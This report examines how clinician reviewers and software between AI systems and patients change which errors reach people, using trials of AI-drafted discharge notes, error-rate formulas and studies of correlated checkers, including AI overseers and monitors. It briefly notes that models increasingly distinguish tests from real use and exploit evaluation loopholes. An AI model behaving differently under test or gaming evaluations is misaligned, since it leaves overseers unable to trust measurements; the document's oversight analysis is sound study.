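# How people and software between an AI system and those it affects change what oversight can catch

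## What stands between an AI system and the people it affects?

A mediation layer is a person, an organisation or a program that receives an AI system's output and decides what reaches the person that output concerns. Examples include a doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter, a content moderator who acts on an automatic flag, and a program that blocks a bank account based on a model's fraud score. The affected persons are the patient, the user whose post disappears and the account holder. They may not know that an AI system was involved.

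Such layers matter for oversight because they can change which errors reach people. A careful doctor corrects a mistake in the AI's draft before sending the letter to the patient, a hurried one misses it, and either may add a new one. Someone who studies the AI's raw output therefore sees different errors from someone who studies the letters.

### The chain and who controls it

When a patient leaves hospital, for example, a doctor writes a summary of the illness, the treatment and the follow-up. The doctors who take over rely on this summary, so a missing diagnosis or follow-up can leave a gap in care just as the patient goes home. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes an application that researchers built to draft these summaries from the electronic patient record, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. A clinician reviews and edits each draft before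 signing it off. The study covered 1,294 real hospital stays, half of them with an AI-generated summary.

| Link | In the discharge example | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | The company that supplies the model |
| Product | The drafting application | The provider |
| Reviewer or software | The clinician who edits the draft | The reviewer, within the time and rules the deployer sets |
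| Decision | Signing the summary, and the care that follows from it | The reviewer, then whoever acts on the summary |
| Affected person and outcome | The patient, and the patient's later health | No single party |

"Provider" and "deployer" are terms from the European Union's AI Act. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) use them in *Whose Risks Count?* to identify the responsible parties in 9,001 AI incidents. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name or trademark. A deployer, such as a hospital, uses the system under its own authority. The researchers also record an upstream provider, the company that supplied the component through which the harm came. If GPT-4o-mini invented a diagnosis in the Imperial tool, OpenAI would be the upstream provider. A student asking a chatbot for homework help is not a deployer, because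 the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

The people responsible for an AI system's output often don't control the system. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, evaluated a tool at a Dutch academic hospital but could not compare it with rival models, because the hospital's record system offered one vendor-supported model and no way to configure another. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers can also change a system without telling its deployers. A doctor may therefore sign for text from a system that neither the doctor nor the hospital can alter, and that may have changed without their knowledge.

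### Where an overseer can look, and when

Along this chain there are four observation points, places where a developer, hospital, auditor or regulator can look for errors:

- **Model output:** what the AI produced before anyone touched it, here the unedited draft.
- **Reviewed decision:** what the layer let through, here the signed summary.
- **Action taken:** what somebody or something then did, such as changing a prescription or booking an appointment.
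- **Outcome:** what happened to the person, such as a recovery or a return to hospital.

Few overseers can see all four points. In the two-month pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note, and it helped create 7,545 notes. Physicians rated 356 of the AI-generated notes for errors, just under 5%, and the vendor supplied the figure for how much of the text physicians had edited. So the evaluators had a small sample at the first point and relied on the vendor to measure what happened between the first and the second.

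Overseers also differ in when they look. Evaluation before release mostly examines model output under test conditions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing of this kind has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even a flawless test of the model alone would leave out the reviewer, who also affects what reaches the patient.

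Monitoring in use means watching the system while it works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time from systemic monitoring. In real-time monitoring, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report for one patient. In systemic monitoring, a designer might watch many cases for a decline in the model's performance and eventually retrain it. An audit is an independent check of decisions, usually after the fact and on a sample. In the paper's example of AI that reads head scans, a senior radiologist audits colleagues' diagnoses.

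Incident reporting starts even later, after somebody has noticed an event and connected it to an AI system. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define it as collecting information about safety- and rights-related events, including those that could have caused harm but didn't. An error that a doctor quietly fixes may therefore qualify, but somebody would have to report it. Public databases mostly hold less than this definition covers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that they rely on news coverage and voluntary submissions, while developers and deployers can gather much fuller records of their own systems, which outsiders cannot analyse. In their securities filings, companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to them.

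### What a layer can do to an output

A layer can pass an output on, correct it, make it worse or discard it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large hospital in Seoul that shows most of these effects. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases, first without AI and then, after an hour's break, by editing AI drafts. Three other emergency physicians scored the unassisted notes, the raw drafts and the edited notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. The experiment used a virtual record system, so no patient's care depended on the notes.

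One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, which is **correcting**. The sixth, the least experienced, left it in, which is **passing on**. With a real patient, this would have produced a delivered error, meaning one still present when the result reaches the affected person. Passing on is the right thing to do when the draft is good.

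**Spoiling** means making a sound output worse. The edited notes scored slightly below the raw drafts on completeness (4.23 against 4.34) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45), which suggests that the physicians sometimes removed or altered something that had been right. The evidence for this is weak, because the scorers agreed only loosely about correctness (an intraclass correlation of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement), and both gaps were no longer statistically significant when Song and colleagues counted only each scorer's first look at each case. The editing also made the notes more concise, which may justify some of the lost completeness. The scorers found the edited notes and the raw drafts about equally useful.

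A trial in Kyoto had the opposite result. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, compared unedited AI drafts of discharge summaries for six simulated eye patients with versions that physicians had reviewed. The raw drafts scored 6.0 out of 10 for overall quality, and the reviewed versions scored 7.8. This trial was also small, with 17 physicians and a single expert scoring each case. One plausible reason for the different results is that the Seoul team had tuned its model on the emergency department's own discharge cases, so its drafts needed fewer corrections and physicians' edits were more likely to make them worse.

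**Discarding** means rejecting the draft and starting again. The physicians in Seoul were asked to edit the drafts, but the handwritten notes from the first session give a fair idea of what would have replaced a discarded one. Those notes scored 4.03 on completeness and 4.20 on correctness, both lower than the raw drafts' scores, and took a median of 69.5 seconds to write, compared with 32.0 with the AI's help. Discarding the draft with the imaginary splint would have prevented an error, but discarding a typical draft would have taken longer and produced a somewhat worse note. An auditor who reads only signed notes cannot tell which happened, because those notes don't include the discarded draft.

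In ordinary use, the categories overlap within a single document. Clinicians in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* changed names, medication doses and test details, rearranged paragraphs into lists, and cut whole passages irrelevant to their specialty. A figure for the share of text changed does not distinguish between these edits.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output too readily. The idea predates current AI systems by decades and comes from research on people working with machines in aviation and in process control, such as the running of nuclear and industrial plants. It covers errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

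Gaube and colleagues use the example of a head-scan tool that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist makes the first error by accepting a highlighted shadow as a bleed, and the second by relaxing when the tool highlights nothing and overlooking a real bleed. The same two errors can occur with written drafts, where omissions may be especially hard to find. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that the reviewer has to recognise what is missing, whereas a false statement is there on the page.

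A gap in a signed note is poor evidence of automation bias, since the physician might have left the same gap without the AI. Song and colleagues found six drafts that left out an item and checked whether the physicians' own handwritten notes for those cases had included it. Of the 36 notes, 21 had not. The invented splint is a better candidate for automation bias because no physician would have come up with it alone, but even there the physician may simply have skimmed the draft.

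### Who stood between the act and the harm?

In the experiments above, researchers kept both the drafts and the finished notes. For harms outside experiments, researchers usually have to reconstruct the layer from news reports. Allmendinger and colleagues do this by asking one question about every incident, "Who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed?"

The four possible answers come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its framework for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2022) includes a criterion called action autonomy, which covers how far a system acts on its own and what role humans play. An earlier OECD presentation (2021) lists four levels, from no autonomy, where the system only supports a human, to high autonomy, where the system acts without human involvement. Allmendinger and colleagues apply the levels to the act that led to harm,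 so the same product can fall under different levels in different incidents. The examples in the table are illustrations, not their codings.

| Level | What happened | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human out of the loop | The act took effect with nobody reviewing it or able to stop it | A chatbot sends a user an abusive reply |
| Human on the loop | The system acted by itself while a person monitored it and could intervene | A car on driver assistance hits a pedestrian while the driver supervises |
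| Human in the loop | A person approved or carried out each decision, draft, alert or score before it took effect | A doctor signs a discharge note that contains an AI error |
| Human support | A person acted, with the system as a tool | Someone writes a threatening letter with a chatbot's help |

Where the material does not show who was involved, the answer is "unknown".

The first of two main rules is that the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die during a conversation about the challenges of ageing. Under this rule, the student is an affected person, and nobody stood between the student and Gemini. If reading the message as it arrived counted as review, nearly every chatbot conversation would have a human in the loop.

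The second rule is that an organisation is in the loop only if a person reviews each case. An automatic threshold or suspension that applies to every output does not count as human review. In the blocked bank account example at the start of this section, the program that acts on the fraud score is a mediation layer, but no human is in the loop.

The coders were two versions of the AI model Claude, which followed a written codebook and supported each label with a quotation. On 100 incidents, the main coder agreed closely with a human across the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Allmendinger and colleagues don't give a separate figure for what stood between the AI system and the people it affected, or report how the 9,001 incidents divide among the four levels. Any such breakdown would be limited by news coverage, because it would miss people, such as a claims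 examiner, whom no journalist mentioned.

For AI agents, which are models that run in a loop and act through tools such as browsers and code, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) offers a partial substitute. Its main tables include 94 records of events in the wild or safety failures in which an agent acted. The agent needed a person's approval to act in only two of these records. It was semi-autonomous in 52, fully autonomous in 33, and an assistant in the other seven. Approval may prevent harm, but these counts can't show that it does, because nobody knows how many agents of each type were in use. Researchers also find flaws in approval-gated agents when they look for them, and another 23 records of such agents come from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 agent incidents at low and high autonomy, similarly draws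 no inference from its own counts because they reflect what became public.

Human supervision can also keep an AI system's failures out of incident statistics. In a case study of self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) excludes every incident involving a Tesla because a human was supervising the car, which therefore did not count as "autonomous". That choice is sensible for tracking driverless cars, but it means the incident rate leaves out crashes of supervised cars.

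## How does a layer in between change the error rate each observer sees?

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 discharge summaries and 100 of them contain an error. The clinicians who review the drafts correct 80 of those but introduce errors into nine of the 900 that had none. So they sign 29 faulty summaries, 20 with errors they missed and nine with errors they made.

In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that the layer corrects or stops) and *d* the rate at which the layer spoils correct output. Then:

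delivered error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

The first term covers the errors that the layer misses, and the second covers the ones it adds. In the example, *e* is 10%, *c* is 80% and *d* is 1%, so the delivered error rate is 2.9%. A developer who tests the model alone measures *e*, or 10%. A manager who counts the corrections in a log measures *e* × *c*, or 8%. Neither of them measures the 2.9% error rate in what patients receive. The formula simplifies by treating every output as either right or wrong, while a real summary can contain several mistakes of very different seriousness.

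### Two hospitals with the same log

Correction logs can't distinguish a good system from a bad one. Take two imaginary hospitals whose reviewers never spoil a correct draft:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI drafts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI error rate (*e*) | 2% | 12% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 90% | 15% |
| Errors in the drafts | 200 | 1,200 |
| Corrections in the log | 180 | 180 |
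| Delivered errors | 20 | 1,020 |

The logs are identical, but Hospital B delivers 51 times as many errors. The log gives only the product of *e* and *c*, so an overseer also needs a separate estimate of one of them, for example from an independent recheck of randomly chosen summaries.

Banks face a similar problem when staff override the credit rating that a statistical model gives a borrower, which they sometimes do to correct a mistake or to hide a risky loan. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, argues that a bank can calculate a model's natural error rate from how well the model separates good borrowers from bad ones, and that this rate helps show whether staff override too often or too rarely. By that standard, changing 1.8% of drafts looks reasonable at Hospital A, where 2% are wrong, but worryingly low at Hospital B, where 12% are.

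Spoiling makes the logs even less informative. If reviewers at both hospitals spoiled 1% of the correct drafts, A would deliver 118 errors and B 1,108, and most of A's errors would come from its reviewers. A log of every change, right or wrong, would list 278 at A and 268 at B.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Review reduces delivered errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*d*. This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes a hypothetical tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If the doctors always replaced DocBot's diagnosis with their own, and were equally accurate on the cases DocBot got right and wrong, they would fix 80% of its errors but spoil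 20% of its correct diagnoses, doubling the delivered error rate from 10% to 20%. To improve on DocBot, they would have to know when it was wrong.

Experts can only partly do this. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI tool that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the tool's correct outputs. If every disagreement fixed an error or spoiled a correct output, review would reduce errors only if the tool was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. That threshold is rough because people who disagree with an output don't always change it.

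A reviewer can also get a high catch rate by objecting to nearly everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when AI overseers received a detailed record of how a piece of work was produced, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false alarm rate on correct work rose from 39% to 60%. Among 500 flawed and 500 correct items, that means seven more errors caught and 105 more false alarms. Somebody has to spend time on each false alarm, even if no correct work is spoiled as a result.

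### The catch rate depends on the AI

A change to the AI can alter *c* as well as *e*. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on the mistakes of four commercial face recognition algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs from one algorithm. Three pairs were true matches and nine were false matches, meaning two different people whom the algorithm would accept as the same person.

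At a lenient setting, where the algorithms falsely match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At a setting 100 times stricter they accepted 21%, because the few false matches left were of people who looked very alike. The catch rate fell from 91.5% to 79%. (Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion section that detection dropped "by more than half", but it was the miss rate that more than doubled.) If those rates held for all false matches at each setting, the stricter setting would cut the number of false matches that get past the volunteers about 40-fold, not the 100-fold that a test of the algorithms alone would suggest.

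The rate at which volunteers accepted false matches also varied nearly twofold depending on the algorithm, even though the four algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who compared only the algorithms' test scores would not see this difference.

The volunteers also failed to accept 33% of the true matches, which would be a very high *d*. Reviewers at work would probably do this less often, since the researchers chose difficult true matches, and including three times as many false matches as true ones may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". The catch rates may also be too high, because the volunteers never saw the algorithm's verdict and so automation bias could not lower them.

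Reviewers may also check less when they expect fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts against company accounts by looking up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. On those figures, nine lookups are worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (nine lookups take 27 minutes, which is 4.5% of 600). When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose. The experiment didn't involve people, but a busy clinician faces the same trade-off, and checking less is a reasonable response to an AI that is rarely wrong. The remaining errors are then more likely to get through.

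### Two checks in a row

People often respond to missed errors by adding a second checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, that is, if the second checker is no more likely to miss an error because the first one did, then 20% of 20%, or 4%, of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the general formula to audits of AI agents. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation of *ρ*:

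share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The product *m*₁*m*₂ is the share of errors that two independent checkers would both miss. The square roots are the standard deviations of the misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. If each checker misses 20% of errors, each standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the 0.04 for independent checkers, which gives 12%. At a correlation of 1, the total is 20%, so the second checker catches nothing that the first one misses.

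If 100 errors enter the chain, the first checker misses 20. A second checker would stop 16 of those 20 if its misses were independent of the first's, but only eight if the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.5. Someone who tested the second checker separately would find a catch rate of 80%, twice its 40% rate on the errors that reach it in the chain.

A second reviewer can also introduce errors. In the example at the start of this section, 2.9% of the delivered summaries were wrong. A second reviewer who caught 40% of those but introduced errors into 1% of the correct summaries would lower the error rate only to 2.7%.

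Correlation between checks raises their joint failure rate most, relative to what independence would predict, when each check is good. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If they were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of cases. With a measured correlation of about 0.3, both fail in 1.67%, nearly seven times as often. Safety engineers know this problem well. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a small chance of a common cause defeating two reliable barriers can account for most of their joint failures.

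Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that *n* checkers whose misses all correlate at *ρ* provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

### Why checkers miss the same errors

Reviewers can miss the same error because they rely on the same source data. If two doctors compare a draft with the same outdated medication list, both may approve the wrong dose. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, analyse groups of reviewers that vote on actions such as shutting down a copy of a database. If an action needs three votes out of five, and three reviewers read the same stale data, a single fault can be enough to get a harmful action approved. Adding voters doesn't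 help if the action still needs only three votes, and neither does using different AI models that read the same data. These results were proved mathematically and checked in simulations, so they don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

Checkers can also share a cue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. Good field evidence on this comes from nurses double-checking each other's medication, a setting without AI. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 doses, but only 36 (1.0%) got an independent one. For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, which the researchers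 call a primed check.

Required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), although each check took 6.4 minutes on average. An auditor who only counted completed checks would have found the nurses following the rule for more than 93% of doses. Double-checks that nurses chose to do without being required to were associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). The study was observational, so the nurses or doses involved may have differed in other ways.

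Trust in the earlier check has a similar effect. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse questioned the need to go through the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* raises the concern that double-checking can also spread responsibility so that nobody feels fully accountable. It cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one check and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. An independent second checker who caught 80% of the remaining errors would have brought the rate down to about 0.6. As one remedy, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards.

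Two reviewers with separate data and no contact may still miss the same subtle mistake, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict.

AI checkers have all these problems, and they may also share a model with the AI they check. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

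Different models also often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. The problem may grow as models improve, since both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors. These studies mostly measured mistakes in doing a task, so their figures can't be used directly in the formula for two reviewers, but they are a good reason not to assume a correlation of zero.

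### A measured gap between a model and its users

A large experiment shows how much results can differ between two observation points. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) describes a preregistered trial with 1,298 UK adults. Participants imagined themselves in medical scenarios that doctors had written, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. They listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

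The user in this trial is also the affected person, so the trial measures the difference in error rates between observation points, not a reviewer's work. Trials of clinicians who review AI output are separate evidence.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

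People without an assigned model did about as well at choosing a course of action and better at identifying relevant conditions. The gap for conditions may be somewhat inflated, because a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The gap is much smaller for the course of action, which is a fairer comparison because there was only one choice to make.

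Bean and colleagues could trace where information was lost because they had records of the conversations. When the models received the full scenario, each named a relevant condition in at least 90.8% of cases. In conversation with participants, they did so in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases. One reason was that participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the scenario. The same model can therefore have a much higher error rate *e* in use than in a test.

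The second loss came after the model answered, when participants left correct suggestions out of their final lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. Simulation may not settle this, because when the researchers replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to how well real people did.

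## What do clinicians catch when they review AI output?

In the trials so far, clinicians reviewing AI output caught some kinds of error most of the time and other kinds rarely, and their edits sometimes made a good draft worse. They have the training to do better than the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial, who chose among a model's suggestions only slightly better than chance.

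### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual reference sources. Half got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

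Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

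Those averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If these physicians did as well as the first group on those cases, the whole gap comes from the three cases with planted errors, where their first choice would have been right only about 62% of the time. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

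In ordinary use, far fewer than half of an AI system's recommendations will probably be wrong. If 5% were wrong, and each had the same effect as in the trial, physicians' first choices would be right about 1.4 percentage points less often across all cases. The effect of each error could be larger in practice, because people may check less when errors are rare. The trial had no group working without AI and no physicians who hadn't taken the course, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better without ChatGPT or whether the course helped.

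In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information would have this effect whatever its source, and that teaching physicians to be uniformly suspicious of AI is the wrong remedy. The trial can't rule out their first point. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from trust in AI in particular. The distinction matters to a hospital deciding how to respond, because a warning about AI might reduce excessive trust in AI but would do little for a physician who accepts an error because it is plausible.

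Their second point is that a warning can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose an AI system is wrong in five cases out of 100, and a warning leads physicians to reject its advice in two more of those five. If the warning also leads them to abandon correct advice and reach a wrong diagnosis in three of the other 95, total errors rise by one.

### The type of error decides what gets caught

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results of a randomised trial at a paediatric emergency department that separately measured two kinds of mistake in AI-drafted documents. The researchers assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. A doctor reviewed each AI draft before signing it. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them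 with AI drafts.

| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Both kinds together | 44 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

The catch rates are imprecise because there were only 22 errors of each kind. Treating each error as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

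The most likely explanation is how each error looks to a doctor who has just treated the child. An unsupported addition is a statement that nothing in the record supports, such as a treatment nobody gave. It conflicts with what the doctor remembers and takes a second to delete. Five of the six physicians in Seoul removed an invented splint, probably for the same reason.

Doctors' notes contain ambiguous abbreviations that an AI model can expand incorrectly. "PE", for example, can mean a physical examination, a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The wrong expansion is still a fluent medical phrase, and the draft contains no sign that the original was ambiguous. To catch the error, the doctor has to go back to the original note and work out what its author meant.

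The trial recorded only what doctors changed, so some may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it didn't matter. None of the discrepancies in the 117 final records was seriously consequential, and families who received AI-drafted papers understood them about as well as the others did (difference −0.01, confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). These results are somewhat reassuring, but finding no serious discrepancy in 58 AI-assisted records is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 20, and dangerous ambiguities are probably less common in an emergency department that sends children home than in an intensive care unit.

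An omission can be hard to repair even for a reader who notices it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a qualitative study, analyses online discussions among clinicians. In one, a clinician in a rehabilitation unit described receiving an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the medications the patient had started. It left out why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers and a particular dose of an anticonvulsant, whether the patient had had a seizure, and whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

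The doctor who treated this patient could have supplied the reasons from memory. The rehabilitation clinician could see that something was missing but had no quick way to find it, and a less experienced reader might have continued the same drugs. The case shows why a reviewer's knowledge of the patient matters as much as their general medical skill, though a single account from an online forum can't show how common the problem is.

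### Better drafts can be harder to review

Reviewers catch some types of error more often than others, so their overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors in the drafts. If 100 errors were split evenly between unsupported additions and wrong expansions, reviewers would let about 45 through at the paediatric trial's catch rates.

Now suppose the developer improves the model so that it makes 80% fewer unsupported additions. That leaves 60 errors, 10 additions and 50 wrong expansions, of which about 38 get past the reviewers. The model makes 40% fewer errors, but the number that get past review falls by only 16%. The reviewers' catch rate drops from 55% to 36%, even though they are working just as carefully.

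If the developer instead removed 80% of the wrong expansions, the drafts would again contain 60 errors, but only about 16 would get past reviewers. The two improvements look identical in a test of the model alone, but the second helps the people who receive the documents much more because it removes errors that reviewers usually miss.

Developers have good reasons to work on invented content first, since it is the most notorious failure of language models and can do great harm. But a hospital needs a catch rate for each type of error to predict how an upgrade will affect its patients. An overall rate measured on last year's model may overstate the share of errors that clinicians will catch in this year's.

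### Why an edit count is weak evidence of safety

Doctors in the paediatric trial edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%), but 20 of the 44 errors in the table were still there when they signed. A hospital manager who saw only the editing rate might reasonably conclude that the doctors were reading the drafts carefully.

Doctors corrected 24 of these errors, so they must have edited at least 24 of the 48 changed drafts for other reasons, perhaps to fix another kind of mistake or just to change the wording. A count of edited documents also doesn't measure the errors in text that nobody changed.

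Low edit counts are just as ambiguous. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) compared how much physicians changed AI-written and physician-written accounts of 100 hospital stays when asked to bring them up to a quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the AI's accounts were better. Those accounts were at least as complete, concise and cohesive as the physicians', but they also contained more confabulations (invented content).

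So the text that needed less editing overall was worse on one of the measures that matter most for safety. Reviewers have fewer reasons to stop and edit well-written text, which may make false sentences easier to miss. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it is a good reason not to substitute the amount of editing for a fact check.

Yesil recommends software that compares unedited AI drafts with the final records. This would identify what doctors changed, which would be a clear improvement on counting edited documents. But an error that doctors miss appears in both versions, so finding it also requires someone to check the unchanged text against the patient's notes.

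### When review improved the documents

The best evidence for review comes from the Kyoto trial, in which raw AI drafts of discharge summaries scored 6.0 out of 10 and edited drafts scored 7.8. Takayama and colleagues also had nine physicians write the same documents without AI, and the physicians' summaries scored 6.9. The differences were larger for referral letters, which scored 5.3 as raw AI drafts, 6.8 when physicians wrote them without AI and 8.0 when physicians edited a draft.

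In that trial, physicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. In the main analysis, the advantage of edited drafts over unaided writing was statistically significant for referrals but not for summaries. Most of the improvement was in general quality. The unedited AI drafts scored about as well on potential for harm as documents physicians wrote themselves.

Review of this kind takes time. Physicians in Kyoto spent an estimated six and a half minutes on each discharge summary when they had a draft, about a minute less than without one. Referrals took them nearly a minute longer with a draft, though neither difference was statistically significant. In Seoul, where editing slightly lowered the scores for completeness and correctness, physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each emergency note. Emergency notes are shorter than discharge summaries, so the times aren't directly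 comparable, but a physician can't check much against a patient's record in half a minute.

Grolleau and colleagues ran a ten-week pilot with real patients on a general medicine unit at Stanford Health Care, summarised in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Every night, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an account of each patient's stay, linked every statement to its source note, and emailed the draft to the responsible physician. Physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts. They used AI text for 219 of the 384 patients who went home (57%).

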